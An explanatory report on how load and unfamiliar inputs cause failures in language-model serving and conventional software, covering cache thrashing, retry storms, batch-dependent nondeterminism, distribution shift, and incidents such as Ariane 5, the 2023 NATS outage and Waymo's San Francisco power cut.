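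Huang and Liu independently found the same failure using a different chip, a smaller model and a different engine. They ran 12 pairs of tests. Ordinary sessions arrived at the same times in both runs of a pair, but one run also had a five-minute burst. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst collapsed and stayed that way until the test ended. Both runs collapsed in two pairs, and neither did in one. When they turned caching off and kept the load within the engine's capacity, which was lower without caching, bursts caused backlogs but no lasting collapse.

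Their measurements show that the engine could not recover on its own because sessions were arriving faster than it could complete them without a working cache. With a working cache, it could complete about 180 sessions an hour. If it had to recompute every call, each session took about 78 seconds of engine time, so it could complete only 46 an hour. Sessions were arriving at 126 an hour, nearly three times that rate.

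The trigger and mechanism are familiar from older systems. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Peter Denning described how programs that shared too little memory could spend their time moving data in and out of it instead of computing, which he called thrashing. Huang and Liu draw the same comparison. In an agent service, however, thrashing also makes each session last longer, so the number of sessions competing for memory keeps growing as new ones arrive.

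How often this happens in real services is less clear. Lu and colleagues scaled two traffic records from the Chinese company Alibaba down to a single deployment and found that the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16–49%. A surge of that size did no lasting damage in their main experiment, but in their simulations an increase of 25–50% did when the engine was already close to its limit.

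### Retries that never catch up

Zhang and Wang tested a retry storm on a language model. Calls normally arrived at 0.6 times the engine's capacity. For 107 seconds they arrived at 2.7 times capacity, which left a backlog of about 182 seconds of work. Each client gave up on a call after 120 seconds and retried up to three times.

Without retries, service recovered eight or nine minutes after the surge. With retries, each call turned into four attempts, so a load of 0.6 became 2.4, and no call that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer in time. The engine still completed work at more than 95% of its capacity, but nearly all of that work was for clients who had stopped waiting. Ranganathan and colleagues saw similar wasted work at Microsoft.

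The test system cancelled abandoned work by sending the engine a stop message when a client gave up. In the runs that Zhang and Wang traced, the message always arrived within half a second. Cancelling brought service back sooner when clients did not retry, but when they did, service did not recover in any run. Across three models, only 12–38% of the calls that arrived after the surge got an answer when clients retried.

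The engine's records suggest why. Cancelled attempts left the queue, but their retries immediately joined the back. The wait settled near 120 seconds because no attempt stayed in the queue longer than that. A typical retry reached the front less than half a second before its client gave up, so the engine had only started on the prompt when the client left and retried again. Of the prompt tokens the engine processed, 79–85% belonged to attempts it later abandoned.

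Whether service collapsed depended on how the backlog compared with the time clients would wait for a reply. After a surge of 1.5 times capacity, the backlog was about 54 seconds of work, and all three models recovered despite the retries. Many real clients wait longer. For example, OpenAI's Python library waits 600 seconds by default, and it restarts the timer whenever more of the reply arrives. A service whose clients wait ten minutes would need a backlog of about ten minutes before the same retry loop could begin.

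### Remedies that worked unchanged

Two controls that engineers already used in conventional services ended the retry storm without any change to the model or the engine. A retry budget limited retries to 10% of first attempts over the last minute. Request coalescing connected each retry to the computation that its earlier attempt had started, so the engine did the work only once.

| Control | Did service recover? | Calls made during the surge that got an answer |
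|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them late |
| Coalescing, with cancellation delayed by 10 seconds | Yes | 100%, some of them late |
| Limit of 100 requests in the engine | Yes | 41% |
| Limit of 100 outside the engine, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94%, many of them late |

The retry budget restored service for later callers but did little for those who called during the surge. Coalescing eventually answered everyone, which matters for an agent that can't finish its task without a reply. An application with no use for late answers may do better with a retry budget and cancellation together, which answered 99% of later calls within 120 seconds, compared with about 89% for coalescing with delayed cancellation.

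Coalescing failed when the system cancelled abandoned work immediately, because a retry then had no work to join. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this, since clients always retried within three seconds. The system also has to recognise that two attempts belong to the same call. OpenAI's Python library did not send an identifier for this by default, so the developer had to add one.

Serving the newest request first is another old technique, which Facebook adopted because the person who has waited longest may already have left. It worked here for much the same reason, since new requests had most of their 120 seconds remaining. Serving the oldest request first under the same limit did not restore service.

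### Remedies that needed redesign

Load shedding, the usual practice of turning away new arrivals so that existing work can finish, was less effective against the cache collapse. Huang and Liu tried it on seven collapsed engines by making new sessions wait whenever 16 were active, and only one engine recovered in the 40 minutes they watched. The sessions already running kept pushing one another out of the cache, and each still had many calls to make.

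Cutting arrivals can let an overloaded engine recover, but the cut may have to be very deep. In one set of simulations by Lu and colleagues, an engine was running at half of its maximum sustainable load when arrivals quadrupled for ten minutes. It recovered when arrivals then fell to 10% of that maximum, but not when they fell to 20%. The operator would therefore have had to turn away more than 60% of ordinary traffic, and turning away 80% was enough.

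Suspending sessions that the engine had already accepted worked much better. Huang and Liu's controller adds up the lengths of all active conversations. When the total exceeds 95% of the cache, it pauses sessions between calls, and it lets them back in when there is room below 75%. All seven engines recovered in under five minutes. The backlog still slowed users' sessions. Those that arrived in the next 20 minutes took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 on an engine that had never collapsed. Denning's remedy for thrashing was also to suspend some programs until the rest fitted in memory, so the controller mainly applies an old idea to conversations.

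The limit also had to count tokens. In another test, the workload changed from short chats to long autonomous tasks after 30 minutes. Limits of 22 or 34 sessions worked for the chats but allowed a collapse once the long tasks began. Limits of 10 or 14 sessions prevented the collapse but made people wait unnecessarily during the first 30 minutes. The token limit avoided both problems.

Lu and colleagues took a similar approach with BASIN, a system that predicts how long each conversation will become and reserves space for it before letting it in. They tested a simpler version, without the predictions, on four Nvidia H200 chips. Its goodput during surges was 2.35 to 3.59 times that of an engine that relied on a larger cache alone. A larger cache raises the load at which the collapse begins but does not always prevent it. When Huang and Liu gave their engine extra cache space in ordinary computer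 memory, four of six bursts still led to a collapse, though it came later.

Restarting machines, which helped AWS, is riskier for an agent service because it empties the cache. Huang and Liu cleared the cache on five healthy engines that were under no extra load, and one collapsed. Operators therefore need to let traffic back gradually after a restart, while the cache refills.

Ordinary load monitoring may give little warning of these problems. Before the surge in Lu and colleagues' experiment, processor use, queue length and memory use all suggested plenty of spare capacity. When cancellation was on during Zhang and Wang's retry storm, the engine left a third to a half of the prompt tokens it processed out of its count, because it recorded a prompt only once the answer had begun. Software that used this count to decide when to add machines would have underestimated the load while the engine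 was overwhelmed. Huang and Liu recommend monitoring how much of each prompt comes from the cache, and how many sessions are active compared with the number the cache can hold.

All three sets of experiments took place in laboratories, on one to four chips at a time. Large services spread their traffic over many machines, and this could help them absorb some surges or let an overload pass from one machine to the next. According to Zhang and Wang, Amazon's Bedrock, which provides access to many companies' models, already stops accepting requests when a queue grows too long, partly to prevent retries from adding to the load.

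## Can load change an answer as well as delay it?

Traffic well below an overload can also change what a language model writes. If an engine always takes the top-scoring token, the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. With random sampling switched off, the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times.

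Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to the same model 1,000 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 had Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight had it as "New York City". The lab traced the differences to the size of the batch in which the engine computed each request.

### From a busy server to a different word

A busier server usually computes more requests together, in larger batches. Batch size affects how the processor divides its sums among its cores. A small batch may not contain enough sums to keep every core busy, so the software splits each sum between cores and then combines the partial results. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums.

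*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers. Two cores compute (a + b) + (c + d) in a batch of one, but a single core computes ((a + b) + c) + d in a batch of four.

On paper the two totals are equal, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

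Writing 10²⁰ + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 disappears before the subtraction.

In the 16-bit arithmetic that language models often use, even far less extreme sums come out wrong. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, which total 1,012. If it adds them one at a time, each step rounds back to 1,000. If it adds them in pairs, the first pair rounds to 1,000, the second makes 8, and their sum rounds to 1,010.

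These errors slightly change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If only two tokens are plausible, with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the first has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂))). Increasing the gap between the scores by 0.1 raises a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but raises one of 99% only to 99.1%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four models on four kinds of processor. Probabilities between about 10% and 90% varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0% or 100% hardly moved.

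A small change matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. An engine that always takes the top token writes a different word in each run.

Each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for every later token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again under load. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost immediately after the first difference. Their meanings may not have diverged as quickly, because one extra word can shift the position of every later word in otherwise similar texts.

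Some changes in batch size have no effect on the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports groups of batch sizes that gave identical results, which can happen when the software adds the numbers in the same order for every batch size in a group.

### How often the answer changes

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, compared running a prompt alone with running it in a batch of 50. The top token changed on 1.0% of 500 prompts. They checked only one token per prompt, and a long answer has many more tokens that could change. Even if each token had only a 1 in 500 chance of changing, independently of the others, 64% of 512-token answers would contain at least one change.

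Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy. They gave a reasoning model with seven billion parameters the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, with sampling off and 16-bit arithmetic:

| Batch size | Accuracy on two processors | Accuracy on four processors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| 16 | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| 32 | 36.7% | 46.7% |

With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, accuracy was 43.3% in all six set-ups. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the range in the table is the difference between 11 correct answers and 16. On a set of 500 problems, the same model scored between 85.4% and 88.6%. When Yuan and colleagues instead sampled 64 answers to each competition problem and averaged the results, accuracy stayed between 54.2% and 55.2%. The small test and the single attempt per problem explain much of the range in the table.

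A newer experiment changed only the load. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, sent 1,319 school mathematics problems to an engine eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy, lightest load | 93.7% | 94.7% |
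| Accuracy, middle load | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy, heaviest load | 94.0% | 94.6% |

Load therefore often changed the wording and occasionally the result, but it did not make the models less accurate overall, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A customer could still get a wrong answer to a particular question because of load. Longer and harder tasks probably produce more changed results, since they have more near-ties and the models in this test could already solve nearly every problem.

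Zhao and colleagues cite a much larger figure from an earlier study of hosted models, in which scores from supposedly identical runs differed by up to 70%. Customers of a hosted service cannot see its batch sizes or hardware, and the provider may change the model between runs, so that gap is weak evidence about load.

It is also unclear whether larger batches make a model less stable. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more in larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found that they varied less. Fu's team used one processor and varied the other prompts in the batch, while Yuan's team varied the type and number of processors.

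Load can also expose a real bug that does make answers worse, as Anthropic's compiler fault did at certain batch sizes.

### The price of repeatable answers

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the processor always add each request's numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change slowed the engine, because a fixed order prevents it from using the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test on a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

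Developers of the open-source engine SGLang built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be much larger on a shared server. In a test by Gond and colleagues, an engine running 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

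Several teams have since reduced the cost:

- Gond and colleagues let the engine write at full speed, then recompute the tokens of selected requests in groups of a fixed size and discard any that do not match. This produced 911 tokens a second in the 11-request test.
- Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill empty places in the batch with dummy requests, so its size never changes. One step of text generation took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 normally and 88.4 with a fixed order of addition.
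- Xin and colleagues fix only the settings that depend on the batch, and tune them for the expected traffic. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the engines' own deterministic modes.

The last method depends on a good forecast of traffic. When Xin and colleagues processed long documents with settings tuned for short chats, one test took more than four times as long as with the right settings. The answers remained repeatable, but a change in traffic could still make the service slow.

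Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against making determinism the default. Someone who tests only a single fixed answer can't see how often the model would have responded differently, and may miss a rare but dangerous response. This is a good reason to test many answers, but it doesn't give much reason to leave rounding to chance. SGLang's deterministic mode can still sample at random if each request comes with a seed, a number that determines the random draws. A tester can use many seeds to look for rare answers and then reproduce any of them exactly.

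### Quality that operators give up on purpose

An operator short of processors can also deliberately give some users worse service, for example by sending their requests to a smaller model or making the model reason less. Unlike the accidental rounding differences caused by batching, this should lower average accuracy.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that a smaller version of the model would handle users' remaining requests once they reached their usage limits. The switch depended on how much each person had used the service, not on how busy the servers were. Anthropic made a related trade of quality for speed when it lowered the default effort in 2026. Anthropic said in its account of the August 2025 faults that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

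Outsiders can't easily check such statements. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs and promises only "mostly consistent" behaviour. It also supplies a code that helps developers notice changes to the system. Fu and colleagues describe earlier work on audits that compare outputs to check whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper model. However, a different word in the output could also come from an ordinary change in batch size.

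Average accuracy is a better guide, but an auditor would need at least several hundred answers from busy periods, and as many from quiet ones, to detect a five-point drop. If accuracy were lower at busy times, the auditor would still have to rule out a bug.

Operators of conventional services make similar trade-offs. For example, a shop can show cached prices while its database catches up. Engineers can usually say what the customer loses, such as ten minutes of price changes. The loss from using a smaller language model varies by question, so the operator has to measure it on the questions that customers ask.

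### Race conditions, timeouts and stale caches

Load can also change conventional software's results by accident. Suppose a ticket program reads the number of tickets sold, adds one and writes the new number back. If two purchases overlap, both can read 99 and write 100, so one sale goes uncounted. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which operation finishes first.

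If purchases arrive at random, averaging λ a second, and the program takes *w* seconds between reading and writing, the chance that another purchase starts in that gap is 1 − e^(−λ*w*). With a gap of 0.01 seconds, the chance is about 1% at one purchase a second and 39% at 50. A busy computer may also take longer over each purchase, which lengthens the gap. The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a race between the two copies of the address-management program.

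Timeouts and caches can have similar effects. A travel site that waits two seconds for airlines to reply may leave out the cheapest fare when the server of the airline offering it is busy. A cache that has fallen behind on updates may show a seat as available after someone else has bought it. In these cases, the customer gets a wrong or incomplete result that looks normal.

A language model engine normally gives the same answers if it receives exactly the same batch again, but timing determines which requests end up in the batch. Many people have explained the variation in language models as a race too, in which a processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.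 *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also separates the two effects, and notes that additions in an unpredictable order are uncommon when modern language models run.

Older scientific software is a closer match. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers in high-performance computing have long known that rounding can vary with the number of cores. One of their remedies was also to add numbers in a reproducible way, which is somewhat slower. In many numerical programs, the difference stays in the last few digits, and an engineer can set a tolerance for it. In a language model, the difference can replace one word with another, and an operator has no simple tolerance for judging whether the new text is acceptable.

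The problem therefore resembles a race condition in its trigger and partly in its symptom. Both problems can vanish when a developer repeats the request on a quiet machine, which makes complaints hard to investigate. In the ticket program, a lock that makes each purchase wait for the previous one will restore the correct count. Fixing the order of addition in a language model makes its answers repeatable but doesn't correct them. In Xin and colleagues' test, SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.6% on the first model, about the same as the ordinary mode. When the deterministic mode gives a wrong answer, everyone who sends that prompt to the same system gets the same wrong answer.

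## What happens when inputs differ from those the system was built for?

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still fail on a prompt unlike anything in its training data. Machine learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Conventional software has a similar weakness, because its programmers wrote the rules and chose the tests with certain inputs in mind.

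### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be an input and *y* the right answer to it. P(*x*) is how often each input occurs, and P(*y*|*x*) is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. How often an input and an answer occur together can be written in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y*|*x*) = P(*y*) P(*x*|*y*)

The kinds of shift differ in which of these quantities changes. Take a model that sorts a company's email into complaints and other messages:

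- In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y*|*x*) does not. For example, more customers write short messages on their phones, but a message that was a complaint before still is one.
- In label shift, P(*y*) changes and P(*x*|*y*) does not. A faulty product brings in many more complaints, worded much like the old ones.
- In concept shift, P(*y*|*x*) changes. The company starts to count refund requests as complaints, so the right answer for the same message is now different.

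Label shift can make a model's output misleading even if the model still recognises each kind of message as well as before. Suppose it flags 90% of complaints and 5% of other messages. If one message in 100 is a complaint, only 15% of the flagged messages are complaints. If 20 in 100 are complaints, the figure rises to 82%.

Concept shift is the hardest to notice, because the incoming messages may look the same as before. It can also build up over years.

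### The same system with a different mix of inputs

A change in inputs can raise the error rate of an unchanged system, whether it uses written rules or a fitted model. If a system gets 2% of common cases and 30% of rare cases wrong, and 98% of cases are common, its overall error rate is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 30% = 2.56%. If a new group of customers makes the formerly rare cases half of the total, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

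John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, popularised the operational profile in the early 1990s partly for this reason. If testers choose test cases in the same proportions as real use, the failure rate in testing predicts the failure rate in service, but only while those proportions continue to match.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, describes a model's data as a weighted mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions. In one example, a model that identifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Its overall accuracy would be 53% if 90% of the images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, and 35% if those proportions were reversed.

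This calculation needs an error rate for every group. If a group never appeared in training or testing, its weight was zero and nobody knows its error rate. Two well-documented failures of conventional software began with such inputs.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the loss to software that had worked on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

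Two identical units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed a way to restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in the last few seconds. Engineers kept the feature on Ariane 5, which did not need it, so that the two rockets would have the same software.

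One number in the alignment calculation depended on horizontal velocity. The program converted this number to a signed 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

Engineers had considered this kind of overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three alone to save processing time, reasoning that each was physically limited or had a wide safety margin. Nobody checked that reasoning against the new rocket's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the fault.

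The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

The number that overflowed had no use in flight, so a wrong value would probably have done no harm, but the shutdown destroyed the rocket. The board explained that the designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, where it makes sense to switch off a broken unit because the other unit is probably healthy. It recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates. The European Space Agency accepted this in *Ariane 501* (1996) and said that a detected fault would no longer shut down the processor.

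### A flight plan with two places called DVL

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped NATS, which runs air traffic control for flights over the UK, from processing flight plans automatically for nearly six hours. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

The plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris followed all the rules. A European system converted it to another format and added extra waypoints, the named positions that define a route. The British software then looked for the waypoint where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did include DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

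The software's data now showed a flight leaving British airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup system received the same plan and did the same. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another waypoint, but the failure needed four conditions at once, including a duplicate close to the UK exit point and an exit point missing from the original plan. The system had processed over 15 million plans without this combination occurring. Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in other software needed at most six conditions, and this failure fits within that limit.

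Fifteen million successes do not rule out a failure every year or two. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n*, in this case one in five million. Five million plans would take 260 days at the busy rate of 800 an hour, and longer at quieter times.

Part of the record also came from an earlier version of the code. In 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version would have sent this plan to a person and carried on. The supplier had largely rewritten the program in 2021 and left out the check that would have done this, which NATS had not known about. NATS had also asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the supplier missed the requirement when writing the program.

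NATS defended the decision to stop, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and that controllers must not receive wrong data. The failure did not directly cause any safety incidents. But staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, and the review panel concluded that the system should have been able to set a faulty plan aside.

### Why a model usually answers anyway

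The flight-plan software stopped because somebody had written a check that an exit cannot come before an entry. A model on its own has no such check. A classifier converts the scores *z* for its *K* possible labels into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*_K))

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs always add up to 100%. If a model that can only label images as "cat" or "dog" receives a photograph of a teapot, it divides the 100% between those two labels. A language model divides it among the tokens in its list. It can produce "I don't know", but it learned when to do so from examples, so this response may be least reliable on inputs that the examples did not cover.

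*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of neural network can assign high probabilities to its predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so an operator can't rely on low probabilities to reveal them. The units in such a network pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores change linearly.

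If an input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top two scores normally keeps growing with distance, whether or not any training example was ever nearby. If there are two labels and the gap is a tenth of the distance, the model's confidence is 73% at a distance of 10, 99.3% at 50 and 99.995% at 100.

The theorem holds for almost every direction unless two labels' scores have exactly the same slope, which would be very unusual in a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard way to correct overconfidence, does not solve the problem. If the constant is ten, the model still reaches the same confidence, but ten times further out.

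The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it could apply directly to a model that receives sums of money, for example. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly cover photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. It also does not directly cover language models, whose input comes from a fixed list of tokens. For these systems, the theorem is a reason not to treat high confidence as a sign that an input is familiar, but it gives no estimate of how often that confidence is misplaced.

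Some designs avoid high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues showed that if a network's scores fade with distance from the training examples, the probabilities it gives each label become nearly equal far away. They also trained ordinary networks to have low confidence on images of random noise, which lowered confidence on images from unrelated datasets too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra label that receives most of the probability far from the training data.

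Conventional programs also keep running on unexpected inputs if nothing checks for them. If the Ariane software had let its number wrap round to a negative value, as many systems do, the alignment routine would have continued with a meaningless result. But an engineer can add a range check to a conventional program in one line, whereas for a model somebody first has to work out what "in range" means.

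### Models that agree only on the usual test

If every cow in a set of training photographs from one farm is standing on grass, one model might learn to recognise the animal and another the grass. Both would do equally well on more photographs from that farm, but only the first would recognise a cow on a beach. The training data does not determine which model the developers will get.

Copies of a model that score almost the same on a standard test can score very differently on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same data, changing only the seed for the random numbers used in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.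 On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated one.

The same thing happened with a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten versions, which differed only in the random starting point of their final training, performed similarly on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a camera type that was not in the training data. The test on the new camera type had only 287 images, but the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain.

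The two versions of the flight-plan software are a rough parallel. Both could process ordinary traffic, but they behaved differently on a plan that was new to both. However, engineers could find the missing check by comparing the two programs, while two copies of ResNet-50 differ in millions of numbers.

### Does broader training help?

D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger classifier that had first learned from a collection of about 300 million images:

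| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 52.0% |

BiT lost 31 points on the pixelated images compared with the standard test, and ResNet-50 lost 56. This suggests that broader training reduces the damage from unfamiliar inputs, but BiT was also bigger, which could explain some or all of the difference.

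BiT was also underspecified. On images with altered contrast, the standard deviation between copies was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. The true variation could be larger, because all 30 copies shared the same initial training and differed only in the final stage.

Today's language models learn from a far wider range of material than either classifier did. Many once-unfamiliar inputs, such as a question in slang or a program in an obscure language, now resemble something in the training data. This breadth also makes it harder to measure how models handle unfamiliar inputs, because developers rarely publish their training data and an outside tester often can't tell whether a question is new to a model. Even broad training can't cover things that didn't exist at the time, such as a refund policy that a company adopted last week.

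### How much worse can a model get?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on the error of a model that chooses between two labels and moves to new data. Apart from a term for sampling error, the limit is:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + *d*/2 + λ

*d* runs from 0 to 2 and measures how easily models of the given type can distinguish the new inputs from the old ones. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new data that any single model of that type could achieve. If the error on old data is 2%, *d* is 0.2 and λ is 3%, the error on new data is at most 15%.

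An operator can estimate *d* without knowing any of the right answers, by training a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. If the second model does no better than guessing, *d* is close to zero. If it misidentifies only 10% of each, *d* is about 1.6, and because the limit includes half of *d*, it is above 80%. A limit that high is useless as a guarantee, but the original model may still work well on inputs that only look different.

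Estimating λ requires correct answers for the new data, which matters most for concept shift. When the email company redefines complaints, its messages look the same as before, so *d* is zero and monitoring the inputs would not reveal the change. But if the new definition changes the correct answer for 20% of messages, λ is at least 20%, because no single model can agree with both definitions on those messages. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related limit with separate terms for covariate shift and for a change in the correct answers.

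Engineers can often state the limits of conventional software more exactly than those of an AI system. The Ariane board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of the conditions in which it would work. For the alignment routine, this could have included a maximum horizontal velocity, which an engineer could have compared with the planned flight.

### Measured losses

Experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy on new data is often more regular than the theory guarantees. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar data. For many kinds of shift, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line when their two accuracies were rescaled and plotted against each other. When the unfamiliar data were new test photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals, rescaled accuracy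 on the originals explained 99.6% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on the new ones among 219 models.

Miller and colleagues found that models still lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount, and the best model on the old test was usually the best on the new one. Some artificial corruptions of images did not follow this pattern. The result seems to conflict with the finding of D'Amour and colleagues that standard scores predicted almost nothing. The two findings probably differ because D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 models with nearly identical standard scores, while Miller and colleagues compared good models with poor ones.

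The most worrying exception involved tissue slides from breast cancer patients. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Training the models first on a large set of ordinary photographs did not make the results more predictable. Adding altered copies of the slides to the training data reduced the variation but did not remove it.

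*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when training data is noisy and contains irrelevant features, models that do better than others on familiar data can do worse than them on unfamiliar data.

None of these studies shows how often a shift causes trouble in practice. Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because accuracy fell when the inputs shifted. They left out others where it did not fall appreciably, including one on recognising objects for self-driving cars in different places.

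### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco exposed its cars to an unusual mix of inputs. The cut affected as many as 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

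Waymo's cars were already designed to handle dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that they treat one as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

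The earlier arithmetic illustrates how this could happen. Suppose cars ask for confirmation at 2% of ordinary junctions and 30% of dark ones. If dark junctions rise from 2% to 50% of the total, requests become more than six times as frequent. Staff who can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive eight would then receive 50. After half an hour, 300 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take seven and a half minutes to be answered. A real queue would grow more slowly because stopped cars send no further requests, but they would also block the traffic behind them. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

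A comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car separately.

The fallback in the British air traffic failure had the same weakness. NATS had seven terminals for entering flight plans by hand, enough for the few plans that the software normally rejected. Waymo had adopted its confirmation procedure when it had fewer cars, and the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. Each organisation had enough staff for the usual number of difficult cases, but in these failures many arrived at once.

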